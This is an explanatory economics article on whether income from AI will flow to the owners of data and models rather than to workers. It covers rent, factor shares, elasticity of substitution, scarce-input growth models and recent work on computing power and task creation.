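# Knowledge as the scarce input: whether income from AI goes to the owners of data and models instead of workers

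## Factors of production, income shares and rents

Economists debate who will receive the income that artificial intelligence (AI) helps to produce. One argument is that once machines and robots are cheap, owning them will pay little, and income will go to whoever owns the knowledge that makes them useful. People used to carry most of that knowledge in their heads, but companies now hold a growing part of it in data and AI models. Economists disagree about whether knowledge will be the scarce input and whether its owners can stop rivals from copying it. They use the same tools to work out what an input earns and why, most of which are older than computers.

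### What an input earns

A factor of production is an input whose supplier earns income for contributing it to production. The traditional factors are labour, land and capital, where capital means machines, buildings and other durable goods made to produce other things.

The standard theory of what each factor earns starts from its marginal product, which is the extra output a firm gets from one more unit of that input while holding the others fixed. In a bakery with two ovens, a third baker might add £200 a day to the value of the bread, after the cost of flour. A fourth might add £140 and a fifth £90, because the ovens are getting crowded. If a baker costs £120 a day, the owner hires the fourth but not the fifth. Other bakeries make the same calculation, and competition for staff pulls the wage towards what the last baker hired adds. Competition sets the rental price of an oven in the same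 way. The ovens would produce nothing without bakers, but the wage reflects only what the last baker adds, so pay depends on scarcity as well as usefulness.

Under constant returns to scale, doubling every input doubles output. If a firm also pays each input the value of its marginal product, the payments add up to the value of the output, and the firm's owners receive only the return on the capital they put in.

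The labour share is the fraction of an economy's or sector's income that workers receive as wages and benefits, and the capital share is the fraction that owners of capital receive. In the textbook case the two add up to one. Real firms often charge more than their costs, which leaves a profit as well. For example, a firm might add £1 million of value in a year to the materials it buys, and pay £600,000 of that to its workers. It uses equipment worth £2 million. Investors could earn 5% elsewhere at similar risk, and the equipment loses 7% of its value a year, so it has to bring in £240,000 a year, its normal return including wear, to be worth keeping. Ignoring taxes, the remaining £160,000 is profit. Labour's share is 60%, and capital's share is 24% if profit is counted separately or 40% if it is included.

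Many studies count all income that is not wages as capital's. *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, a review of the research by Grossman and Oberfield (2022), explains that when economists instead estimate the normal return on capital, some income is left over that cannot be clearly assigned to either labour or capital. Karabarbounis and Neiman call this factorless income. It could be a return on unmeasured capital, profit from market power, or an error in the estimated normal return. Karabarbounis and Neiman found none of these explanations fully satisfactory but thought error was the most likely. Self-employment also makes labour and capital income hard to separate, since a plumber with a van earns a single income for labour, equipment and risk.

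### Rent

In economics, a rent is income above what it takes to keep an input in its present use. Most machines earn a rent only briefly. If lorries brought in much more than their normal return, investors would order more of them, and the extra supply would push the return back down. Good farmland can go on earning a rent because its supply can't be expanded in the same way.

The English economist David Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), explained rent using three grades of land. With the same labour and capital, they yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn (a quarter was a measure of grain). While the best land is plentiful it earns no rent, because a farmer asked to pay could use equally good land elsewhere for free. When the population grows, farmers have to start on the 90-quarter land. The best land then earns a rent of 10 quarters, since a farmer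 keeps 90 whether he pays that rent or works the poorer land for free. When the 80-quarter land comes into use, rents rise to 20 quarters on the best land and 10 on the second grade, without the landlords doing anything.

Ricardo defined rent as the payment for the soil itself. If one of two equally fertile farms has barns, drains and fences, its tenant pays more, but the difference is a return on the investment in those improvements. Ricardo also held that the price of corn determines the rent, writing that "a rent is paid because corn is high". On this view, if every landlord waived the rent, bread would cost the same and some farmers would live like gentlemen.

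An input can be indispensable and still earn no rent. In Ricardo's account, brewers cannot work without air and water but pay for neither, because the supply is unlimited. Air would earn a rent if it were scarce, varied in quality and could be owned.

Improvements in production can also reduce rents. In another of Ricardo's examples, farmers apply four equal portions of capital to the land, which yield 100, 90, 80 and 70 quarters. Each portion earns a rent equal to the difference between its yield and that of the last portion, so the total rent is 30 + 20 + 10 = 60 quarters. An improvement then adds 25 quarters to the yield of every portion. The best three now produce 345 quarters, more than the 340 demanded, so farmers withdraw the fourth portion and the total rent falls to 30. Ricardo expected population growth to restore the rent eventually, but until then the improvement halves the income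 of the landowners, who own the scarce input.

Landlords can earn rent without colluding. Land earns its marginal product like any other input, and the payment is a rent because the land would exist even if no one paid for it. A monopolist earns rent by holding supply below what it could cheaply provide. For knowledge, monopoly rent matters more.

### A recipe, a patent and a machine

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) bases a theory of economic growth on the fact that a second copy of a recipe costs almost nothing, while a second lorry costs about as much to build as the first. It classifies inputs by two properties, rivalry and excludability. An input is non-rival if many people can use it at once without using it up, and rival otherwise. An input is excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. Rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability depends on both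 the law and technology such as encryption.

A machine is rival because only one factory can use it at a time, and excludable because its owner can lock other firms out. A recipe is non-rival because any number of people can use it at once. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a survey of Romer's work, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, sugar, salts and minerals that saves children with diarrhoea from fatal dehydration. Anyone may use the formula, so it earns no rent. A patent makes a recipe excludable for a limited time by giving its holder the right to forbid others to use it. The recipe is still as easy to share as before, so the law makes it scarce, unlike fertile land, which is naturally scarce.

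A skill, like a machine but unlike a recipe, can be used in only one place at a time. Romer's example is the ability to add, which is tied to one person's body and costs as much to teach to the second person as to the first. It is also lost when that person dies, whereas software can outlast its owner.

When ideas are an input, a firm cannot pay every input its marginal product, because ideas are non-rival. Romer imagines a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with a $10 million factory and 100 workers. To make 200,000, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can use the same design. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of making one more drive, revenue covers the wages and the interest on the factory but leaves nothing for the engineering. Jones makes the general point that paying the rival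 inputs their marginal products uses up all the output, so some of them must be paid less than that if ideas are to earn anything.

A firm that pays for its own research has to charge a markup, meaning a price above the cost of producing one more unit. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which awarded Romer a share of the 2018 economics prize, explains in *Integrating nature and knowledge into economics* (2018) that the firm needs some monopoly power to do this, and that it can have that power only if the idea is excludable enough.

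A markup does not prove that the firm earns a rent, though. In Romer's model anyone can start designing new goods, and firms keep entering until the expected income from markups just covers the cost of the research. Such a firm takes in far more each year than it spends on production, but over the life of the design it earns only a normal return. To earn more, it needs something that newcomers cannot match at similar cost.

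### The elasticity of substitution

When an input becomes abundant, its owners have more of it to sell but at a lower price. Their share of income can rise or fall, depending on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) defines this elasticity as the percentage change in capital per worker divided by the percentage change in the ratio of the wage to the rental price of capital.

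If machines become 10% cheaper relative to labour and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, firms use about 5% more machines per worker, and their spending on machines falls relative to wages. If the elasticity is 2, they use about 20% more, and their spending on machines rises relative to wages. Economists call inputs complements when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

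The usual formula for an economy with two inputs is the constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on capital and labour it reads

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is output, L is labour, σ is the elasticity and K is effective capital, which counts machines by what they can do, so that doubling it can mean twice as many machines or machines twice as good. Differentiating gives capital's marginal product, ½K^(ρ−1)Y^(1−ρ). Multiplying by K gives capital's total income, ½K^ρY^(1−ρ). Labour's income has the same form with L in place of K, so dividing one by the other leaves

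capital income ÷ labour income = (K/L)^ρ.

When K = L = 1, the ratio is 1 and each side gets half the income. Doubling K changes the ratio to 2^ρ.

- If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and the ratio is ½. Labour's share is 1/(1 + ½), or about 67%.
- If σ = 2, then ρ = ½ and the ratio is √2, about 1.41. Labour's share is 1/(1 + 1.41), or about 41%.

When σ = 1, the case described by the Cobb–Douglas function that textbooks often use, the ratio stays at 1 however much capital there is. The table gives the rounded amounts, with output starting at 100.

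| | Output | Labour income | Capital income | Labour share | Income per unit of effective capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the doubling | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| After, σ = 0.5 | 133 | 89 | 44 | 67% | 22 |
| After, σ = 1 | 141 | 71 | 71 | 50% | 35 |
| After, σ = 2 | 146 | 60 | 85 | 41% | 43 |

A unit of effective capital earns less after the doubling in all three cases. With σ = 0.5, the fall is so steep that capital owners earn less in total from twice as much capital. Workers' total income rises in all three, even where their share shrinks. More elaborate models can produce falling wages. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), which adds ordinary physical capital to labour and AI, more AI lowers the labour share whenever the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above 1, but lowers the wage only when it is above about 3.

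Cheaper machines lower labour's share only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is above one, and most evidence suggests that it has not been. Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity from 121 studies. The average was 0.9. It fell to 0.5 once they corrected for researchers' tendency to publish large, statistically significant results, and to 0.3 when they also gave more weight to the better methods. Karabarbounis and Neiman compared countries and estimated 1.25, and on that basis attributed about half of the worldwide decline in the labour share to cheaper investment goods. Grossman and Oberfield doubt this because the estimate conflicts with many others, and because investment goods also became cheaper between the 1950s and the 1970s, while the labour share held steady.

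It is unclear how far any of this carries over to AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models developing economies, warns that existing estimates concern traditional capital, and software that drafts contracts may replace labour more readily than a loom did. Haver Analytics' commentary *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) treats a falling labour share as the "surefire marker" that firms are adopting AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. But if agents and workers are complements, cheaper agents would raise the labour share, and anyone watching for that marker could miss their adoption.

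Technology can also change the formula. When a machine takes over a task that only people could do before, capital's weight rises above ½, which can lower labour's share at any elasticity. In the example with σ = 0.5, capital's weight would have to exceed two-thirds before labour's share fell below its initial half. Grossman and Oberfield therefore distinguish a direct shift in technology towards one input from the response of shares to the new prices. The direction of that response depends on whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

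### Kaldor's stable shares

For much of the twentieth century, economists thought labour's share of income changed little. John Maynard Keynes called its stability "a bit of a miracle" in 1939, and Robert Solow later suggested that, like most miracles, it might be an optical illusion. Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share* cites both remarks. In 1961 Nicholas Kaldor included steady shares of wages and profits among the "stylized facts" that any theory of growth should fit. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019), in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, note that Kaldor's paper summarized patterns others had reported and presented no systematic data.

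Stable income shares are consistent with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between capital and labour, but they do not prove it. For a given elasticity, the shares depend only on the ratio of effective capital to effective labour. If better techniques make workers more effective as fast as capital accumulates, that ratio stays constant, and so do the shares, whatever the elasticity.

Later American data contradicted the belief that labour's share of income is stable. Herrendorf and colleagues find no trend in the US labour share before 1990 and a decline since. Sachs (2019), in *R&D, Structural Transformation, and the Distribution of Income*, dates the visible break to around 2000 and argues that the earlier stability was misleading, because growth in sectors that were hard to automate hid labour's losses in the others. Britain's labour share fell in the 1970s and 1980s and then, on Herrendorf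 and colleagues' figures, returned to its long-run average of two-thirds.

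## The argument in five premises, and a model with a scarce third input

When labour's share of income falls, somebody else's share rises, and the obvious candidates are the people who own the machines. The argument about knowledge picks out a different group. It has five premises:

1. Machines, and software that does the work of employees, become cheap.
2. Production still needs a scarce complement, meaning an input that the cheap ones need, cannot replace and cannot quickly get more of.
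3. The scarce complement is knowledge, and companies can take it out of workers' heads and embed it in data, code and AI models.
4. The owners of those data and models can exclude others from using them, and can therefore charge more than it costs to supply them.
5. The resulting income is large enough, and its ownership narrow enough, to move a noticeable part of national income from workers to a few owners.

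Suppose a robot that can repair boilers costs less than a technician's van. It still needs a diagnosis of the fault, and at present experienced technicians have the know-how for that and charge for it. A company with records of a million repair visits might train a model to make the diagnosis. If four rivals have similar records, competition pushes the fee down towards the cost of running the model, and households get cheap repairs. If nobody else has such records, the company can charge nearly as much as a technician would have. The money then goes to the company's shareholders, who could be ten founders or the pension funds of half the country.

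### Owning the robots

In IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world*, Harvard economist Richard Freeman makes the older and simpler claim that income goes to whoever owns the robots. He imagines a robot that can do your job and earn your current pay. If you own the robot, you keep the income and have your time free. If someone else owns it, they collect what you used to earn and you have to look for other work at lower pay. Freeman concludes that workers should own part of the capital that replaces them, preferably through employee ownership like that at John Lewis in Britain and Mondragon in Spain.

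The thought experiment assumes that the robot keeps earning a worker's wage, which it can do only while robots are scarce. Suppose a robot costs £10,000 a year to own and run, including a normal return on the purchase price, and does work that used to cost £30,000. As with lorries, investors would keep adding robots until the work cost about £10,000. A household that had bought a robot as insurance against unemployment would then earn only a normal return on its savings. The £20,000 difference would go to customers through lower prices, unless the robots needed something else whose owner could charge for it.

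Freeman's article cites Herbert Simon for the principle behind this. Simon showed in 1965 that in an economy with full employment, a technical advance raises the pay of inputs in inelastic supply (those whose quantity responds little to price) relative to the pay of inputs in elastic supply. He thought this would benefit workers, because the number of machines grows faster than the number of people. The argument about knowledge relies on the same principle, but ordinary labour may not remain the input in short supply.

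Freeman's main example also fits knowledge better than it fits robots. A university replaces a calculus lecturer with a recorded course, which costs almost nothing to show to one more student. The lecturer gains only by holding rights over the recording or shares in the firm that made it. No one in the example gets rich by owning the computers that play the video. For a worker seeking protection from automation, shares in a company that leases out robots could therefore be a very different investment from shares in a company that owns the data and models the robots run on.

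The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recently defended a version of the claim about owning machines, which the newsletter article *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* discusses. They argue that robots will become such good substitutes for workers that investors can keep adding them without the return falling very fast. Capital's share of income would then keep growing, as the French economist Thomas Piketty predicted. Their disagreement with the argument about knowledge is therefore over its second premise. If machines can eventually supply everything that production needs, there will be no scarce complement whose owners could take the income.

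### From people with ideas to a third input

*New World Order*, a 2014 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Brynjolfsson, McAfee and Spence, argued that cheap technology would hurt the owners of machines as well as workers. Software and robots are capital, and companies can copy software for almost nothing. As they add cheap capital, existing capital loses value. As an example of who gains instead, the essay gives the 14 creators of Instagram, the photo-sharing service. They needed few employees and little equipment, and sold the service after a year and a half for nearly $750 million.

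The essay already contains the premises that machines become cheap and that another input stays scarce, but that input is human: "People with ideas, not workers or investors, will be the scarcest resource." Companies that own data or models have no special role in its argument.

Later papers turned the idea into a formal model, and the name for the scarce input changed. Benzell and Brynjolfsson (2019), in *Digital Abundance and Scarce Genius*, called it genius. They described good ideas that firms own and accumulate as "alienable genius", which can be separated from its holder and transferred to another owner. Benzell, Brynjolfsson and Saint-Jacques (2021), in *Digital Abundance Meets Bottlenecks*, called the scarce input a bottleneck, or B. They changed the name to architects when the paper appeared in January 2022 as *Digital Abundance Meets Scarce Architects* (Brynjolfsson, Benzell and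 Saint-Jacques, 2022).

They wanted to explain two trends that seemed incompatible. Since the 1980s, the wages of ordinary American workers had stagnated, which many economists blamed on automation. Real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation, had also fallen. But if robots were replacing workers profitably, firms should have competed to borrow money to buy robots, pushing interest rates up.

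In a model with only two inputs, better technology cannot produce both trends. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers get 60 and the owners of capital 40. A new technology lets the same workers and machines produce 110. Competition leaves no extra profit, so the whole 110 goes to workers and capital owners. If total wages fall to 55, capital owners also get 55, and the return on each machine rises by more than a third. That high return then attracts investment, which lowers the return, but in the standard model more machines per worker also raise wages.

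Benzell and colleagues acknowledge that slower productivity growth could instead have held down both wages and interest rates. A glut of savings could also have lowered interest rates, but they point out that investment should then have boomed, and American non-financial companies were investing at a flat or falling rate.

### How the model works

The model adds a third input to take the income that workers and machines lose. Its production function is

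Y = (β₁^(1/σ) T^((σ−1)/σ) + β₂^(1/σ) (zB)^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Y is output, and T is ordinary production, which is what capital and labour make together. B is the quantity of the scarce input, z is its productivity, and β₁ and β₂ are weights. The elasticity of substitution σ, which measured how easily machines replace workers in the earlier two-input example, now measures how easily ordinary production replaces B. Firms compete, every input earns its marginal product, and the supply of B is fixed.

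If technology makes ordinary production more abundant without changing how labour and capital divide its income, labour's share of total income falls whenever σ is below 1. For small changes, wages and interest rates themselves fall only when σ is lower still, below B's share of income. When T grows by 1%, its price falls by B's share of income divided by σ. If B gets half of all income and σ is 0.5, the price also falls by 1%, so workers and capital owners earn the same total as before. With a smaller σ, the price falls by more than the quantity grows, and they earn less in total from producing more.

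In a numerical example of a large change, T and B have equal weights, σ is 0.5, and labour receives 60% of T's income and machines 40%. The production function then simplifies to Y = 2TB/(T + B). At first T and B both equal 1, and output is scaled to 100. Then a new technology doubles T with the same number of workers and machines.

| | Output | B's income | Labour income | Machine income | Labour share |
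|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 30% |
| T doubles, σ = 0.5 | 133 | 89 | 27 | 18 | 20% |
| T and B both double | 200 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 30% |
| T doubles, σ = 0.8 | 139 | 76 | 38 | 25 | 27% |
| T doubles, σ = 2 | 146 | 60 | 51 | 34 | 35% |

Output rises by a third, but B's share rises from 50% to 67% and labour's falls from 30% to 20%. Wages and the income from each machine both fall by 11%. If B then doubles too, the shares return to their original levels and wages are double what they were at the start. If σ is 0.8 and B stays fixed, labour's share still falls, but wages rise by 27%.

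If T doubles again while B stays fixed, output reaches only 160 and wages are 36% below where they began. With B fixed, output can never pass 200, however much T grows. But if B grows by 9% when T doubles, wages do not fall. The fall in wages therefore depends on B being almost completely fixed.

Benzell and colleagues get similar effects in a version fitted to American data, with σ at 0.33. Making ordinary workers 10% more productive raises output by 3.6% but lowers their wages by 2.7%, because it adds to an input that is already abundant. Increasing B by 10% raises ordinary wages by 4.9% and cuts the price of B by 13.6%. This version reproduces the falls in the shares of ordinary labour and ordinary capital quite closely, but the fit is not an independent test because they chose σ and the weights to match the same data.

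The model does not determine who receives B's income. If B were a skill that all workers had, workers would receive 80% of output in the first row of the table, and 87% if T doubled. The authors make the same point when they note that some of B's income must fall outside official wage figures, or the measured labour share would rise. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) presents a model in which automated goods become ever cheaper while resources such as land, energy connections and specialised chips stay scarce. It includes a separate term for ownership because, without one, the model "describes demand but not who receives scarcity rents".

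### Measuring B

Benzell and colleagues estimated B's share of income in American non-financial corporations by adding the pay of the highest-paid 3% of workers to residual profit. They based the 3% figure on tax returns for 1960 to 2008. Most wages in those returns fit a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale, but the highest incomes fit a power law, in which a few people earn many times as much as others who are themselves very well paid. Roughly 3% of workers have belonged to this power-law group since 1980.

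A corporation's value added is its sales minus the goods and services it buys in. Residual profit is what remains of that after wages, taxes on production and a normal return on ordinary capital. The normal return is based on the interest rate on top-rated corporate bonds, minus expected inflation and plus an allowance for wear. For B, some income that owner-managers earned by working but reported as profit is counted as pay.

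By this measure, B's share of value added rose from a low of 6.7% in 1984 to a peak of 31.4% in 2006. About half of the increase came from top pay and half from profits and intangible assets. The housing boom raised the peak. Business buildings gained 11% in value in 2005, and the method subtracts such gains from the cost of capital, which increased the residual. In 2012 residual profit was 10.8% of value added, compared with almost nothing in the mid-1980s.

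Half of the rise in B's share was therefore pay, which went from ordinary employees to extremely well-paid ones. That increased inequality, but only the other half, which was profit, could be evidence that income is shifting towards the owners of data and models.

The profit half depends heavily on the interest rate. The earlier example of a firm with £2 million of equipment assumed a 5% return, which left £160,000 as profit. If the interest rate fell to 2% and nothing else changed, the equipment would need to earn £60,000 less and the profit would rise to £220,000. When interest rates fall, a calculation that uses them to estimate B will therefore tend to show B rising, which is also what the theory predicts.

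Karabarbounis and Neiman suspect that errors in the normal return explain much of this unassigned income. Benzell and colleagues disagree, citing earlier work by Benzell and Simcha Barkai that measured the profit share in three other ways, using accounting profits, markups, and an assumed constant real interest rate. All three showed an increase since the 1980s. Holding the interest rate constant answers the circularity objection, but it doesn't settle what the unassigned income consists of.

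### Scarce people or scarce data

The paper's preferred interpretation of B is the work of exceptional people. In data on 3,413 firms from 1990 to 2014, chief executives earned more in industries that used more information technology, even after allowing for company size. The paper suggests that technology lets a manager direct a larger business, so good decisions become worth more. The finding is a correlation, and the paper calls this part of the work exploratory.

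They also offer two readings in which B belongs to firms. One is organisational capital, such as the business processes a company must rebuild to make full use of AI. They include data from customer interactions here, alongside other items such as brand loyalty. The other is what they call virtual real estate, meaning a position that only one or a few owners can occupy, like a social network that everyone has already joined. Patents and trade secrets also count. They compared their estimates with the market value of companies and concluded that firms owned roughly half of the increase in B's value since 1985. But they measured intangible assets by subtracting a company's financial and physical assets from its total value, and the result is often negative.

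Stars and firms may also share the income from a star's work. A brilliant engineer who builds a system inside one company can't take all of it to a rival, so the company can keep some of the system's earnings as profit. On this account, technology companies' profits come partly from the past work of talented people, which the companies now own. Premise 3 extends this idea to the knowledge of ordinary workers.

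That extension conflicts with one reason Benzell and Brynjolfsson give for the fixed supply of genius, which is that nobody can digitise it. Under Premise 3, companies can digitise knowledge, which makes it non-rival, like a recipe. In the boiler example, the technicians' know-how would no longer be naturally scarce. Only computing power, secrecy, law or the cost of building a competing model would limit its use.

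The argument about AI therefore depends more on premise 4 than the B model does on any comparable assumption. In the B model, no owner restricts supply, and B earns its marginal product under competition. The model supports the idea that income can shift from both workers and machines to a fixed complement, but it provides no evidence that data and AI models are such a complement or that their owners can keep them scarce.

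Benzell and colleagues also show that if firms could build more B at a constant cost, automation would no longer lower interest rates. Investors could put their money into either B or ordinary machines, so the two would have to earn similar returns, and automation that reduced labour's share would raise both. Collecting data and training models are ways of investing in B. The original result holds only if B becomes more expensive as firms build more of it, perhaps because fast expansion is costly or because they have already used the best opportunities.

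*Data and Inequality* (Groh, 2026) models an owner who can restrict access to data. Firms have to rent machines before they know how profitable their business will be, but can hire workers afterwards. With data, a firm can predict its profitability first and rent the right number of machines. If machines and workers are complements, wider access to data raises wages. Without data, unprofitable firms hold machines that highly profitable firms could have used, and the shortage limits how much the profitable ones gain from hiring.

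A monopolist in Groh's model can supply data to every firm at no cost but doesn't always want to. When more firms have data, they compete for the same workers and machines, and each firm's advantage from having data shrinks. If machines and workers are strong complements, the monopolist leaves some firms without data, and wages are lower than they would be if data were free. But for a range of elasticities starting at 1, the monopolist sells to every firm and wages are the same as under competition. The monopolist still collects a fee, which comes out of other firms' profits. An owner of data can become rich at the expense of other business owners while workers lose nothing, so premise 5 doesn't follow from premise 4.

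### Interest rates since 2020

The B model was built to explain falling real interest rates, but they have since risen. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, study the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of it for the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, after decades of decline. Market rates have risen too. Poleg, in *5- and 10-year real interest rates*, charts yields well above the near-zero levels of the 2010s. The yield on ten-year inflation-linked government bonds was 2.78% in October 2026, up from 2.18% in June, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*.

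The reversal counts against using the B model as a general account of the economy, but the model does allow interest rates to rise. In the fitted version, 10% more B raises the interest rate by 4.9% of its initial level in the short run. A technology that shifts enough of ordinary production from workers to machines also raises the rate. In one such case, output grows by 3.6%, capital's share of income from ordinary production rises to 40%, and the interest rate rises by 13.5%.

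The effect of AI on interest rates is hard to isolate. Christensen and Rudebusch tracked four market-based estimates of the natural rate in three-day windows around the releases of important AI models. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in those windows but rose over the whole period. News about government borrowing accounted for about a fifth of the rise and news about monetary policy for none of it, which leaves most of the rise unexplained. The B model would predict a fall around AI releases if investors expect AI to make ordinary capital abundant, though investors could have had other reasons for buying bonds on those days. Christensen and Rudebusch also warn that their sample is short and that they may have misclassified some events.

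Building AI, by contrast, increases the demand for funds, which on its own raises real interest rates. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, reports that the five largest investors in AI data centres spent $200 billion on capital projects in 2024 and may spend close to $1 trillion by 2027. So far a fall in housing investment has largely offset this demand, and total private investment has stayed at roughly the same fraction of American GDP since 2018. Higher rates during a construction boom are weak evidence of what machines will earn once they are plentiful.

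The five premises imply that competition will hold machine owners to the normal return, whether interest rates are high or low. At a real interest rate of nearly 3%, owning ordinary machines can pay reasonably well without earning any rent. Unless interest rates fall again, the claim that owning machines will pay little is true only in comparison with owning the scarce input.

Software prices bear more directly on premise 1, because programming is where companies have used AI most heavily. Horwich finds that American price indexes for software, which used to fall, have been flat or rising since generative AI arrived. This is partly a measurement problem, because the consumer index includes memory sticks and similar storage, which data centres have made more expensive. Software companies also have to pay for hardware and for the AI they use. But if AI has already made software much cheaper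 to produce, steady prices could mean that sellers are keeping the savings as higher markups, as one would expect from premise 4. A price index alone can't show whether this is happening or production costs haven't fallen.

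## What is scarce once machines are cheap: knowledge, computing power, tasks or people

Under premise 2, production will still need a scarce input once machines are cheap, and under premise 3, that input is knowledge. Several economists also assume cheap machines but conclude that something else will be scarce, such as the chips that AI runs on, the tasks that customers will pay for, land and minerals, or people.

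*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that economists call a good scarce whenever its price is above zero, so robots could be plentiful and still count as scarce. The paper finds it more useful to separate reproducible inputs, which people can make more of, such as computers and robots, from irreproducible ones such as land. If AI and robotics could do all human work, labour would become reproducible too, and wages might fall relative to the prices of housing, energy and food. The knowledge in an AI model is hard to place in either group, because the model's owner can copy it freely but rivals may not be able to.

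### Computing power, problems and human time

Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, divides income among the owners of computing power (the chips and data centres that AI runs on), the owners of problems, and people who sell their time. A problem is a piece of work that someone will pay for, such as a complaint to answer or a scan to read, and solving it produces a value of 1.

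The underlying model, from *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025), describes how firms use tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people cannot fully write down. A person or an AI agent tries to solve a problem and, when stuck, can ask somebody who knows more. Each request takes some of the helper's time, even if the helper doesn't know the answer.

Suppose a novice can solve 20% of problems alone, AI can solve 80%, and an expert can solve 95%. Suppose also that asking for help takes half as long as working on a problem. The earnings of the novice and the expert depend on which input is scarce.

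At first there are more problems than people and AI can handle, so problems cost nothing and computing power is scarce. One unit of computing power runs an AI agent that produces 0.8 on its own, so competing firms bid the rental price of a unit up to 0.8. Alone, the novice would get stuck on 80% of problems and need AI help with those. Each request uses half a unit of computing power, so the help takes 0.4 units and costs 0.32. With that help the novice solves 80% of problems and keeps 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48.

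The expert does better by supervising AI agents. Each agent gets stuck on 20% of its problems, so the expert has time to help ten agents. Together they solve 9.5 problems, the computing power costs 8, and the expert keeps 1.5. Garicano compares computing power to fuel and says people earn their pay by saving it.

Now suppose there is more than enough computing power for AI to work on every problem. If AI can work without people, the rental price of computing power falls to zero. Firms compete for problems instead and will pay up to 0.8 for one, the amount AI can earn from it. Nobody hires the novice or anyone else who knows less than the AI. The expert still earns 1.5, because a problem and the AI agent to work on it together still cost 0.8.

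The rest of the income goes to whoever owns the problems. Ide and Talamàs say that their model doesn't explain where problems come from, so it doesn't identify these owners. In practice, the owners might be hospitals with patients, insurers with policyholders or firms with long government contracts.

If AI is just as plentiful but can only assist people, however, every problem takes up someone's time, so human time limits output, while problems and computing power are free. With free AI help, the novice solves 80% of problems and keeps all the income from them, 0.8. The expert can earn 0.95 by working alone, and perhaps more by helping other people, but can no longer run a team of AI agents. Ide and Talamàs find that this kind of AI helps the least knowledgeable people most, but that total output is lower than with AI that works alone, because some computing power sits idle.

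Garicano thinks radiology is an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 AI systems were beating radiologists on some benchmarks. Yet in September 2025 Garicano reported that demand and pay for radiologists were at record highs. One explanation is that unusual cases and legal liability keep a person involved in every scan. If so, radiologists' income depends partly on rules that could change, and better AI might not reduce it until they do.

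### What it costs to create a task

The analysis so far assumes a fixed number of problems, but entrepreneurs can create more. A patient's wish to be healthier becomes a task that AI can do for money only after someone specifies the job, finds the right data, arranges to check the result and settles who is liable for mistakes. Garicano calls the cost of these steps the packaging cost, C.

Competition between entrepreneurs keeps the price of a problem from staying above C. The price also can't exceed 0.8, the value that AI can get from a problem by working alone. Whatever remains goes to computing power:

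price of a problem = the smaller of C and 0.8

price of computing power = 0.8 − price of a problem.

If C is 0.3, a problem costs 0.3 and a unit of computing power costs 0.5. Entrepreneurs keep creating tasks until they have used up the spare computing power. The novice pays 0.3 for a problem and 0.2 for AI help, and keeps 0.3. The entrepreneurs only cover their costs, so they earn no rent.

If C is 0.9, packaging a task costs more than the result is worth, so nobody creates new tasks. Computing power sits idle and costs nothing. The owners of existing tasks receive 0.8 for each, and the novice is out of work again.

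| | Price of computing power | Price of a problem | Novice's pay | Expert's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce computing power | 0.8 | 0 | 0.48 | 1.50 |
| Plentiful AI that works alone | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Plentiful AI that needs a person | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | at least 0.95 |
| AI works alone, new tasks cost 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| AI works alone, new tasks cost 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.50 |

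The AI solves 80% of problems in every row, so its ability alone doesn't determine who gets the income. Garicano concludes that low-skilled people become redundant only if AI can work alone, computing power exceeds the available problems, and new tasks are expensive to create.

This conclusion depends on C staying the same however many tasks entrepreneurs create. If they package the easy tasks first, C will rise as they create more. At a C of 0.6, computing power would earn only 0.2 and the novice 0.12.

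Packaging costs could also differ between companies. Suppose one company has records and procedures that let it package each task for 0.3, while every rival has to spend 0.9. As long as computing power remains plentiful, each new task sells for 0.8 and the company makes 0.5 on it. That 0.5 would be a rent on the company's knowledge, even though tasks would appear to be the scarce input.

### Computing power that can replace anyone

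In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all economically valuable work, including physical work, if it has enough computing power. He uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the know-how that makes this possible. He also assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, which may include producing food and energy and doing science, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, which may include hospitality and crafts, can stay at its present level without limiting growth. In the long run, the economy automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people.

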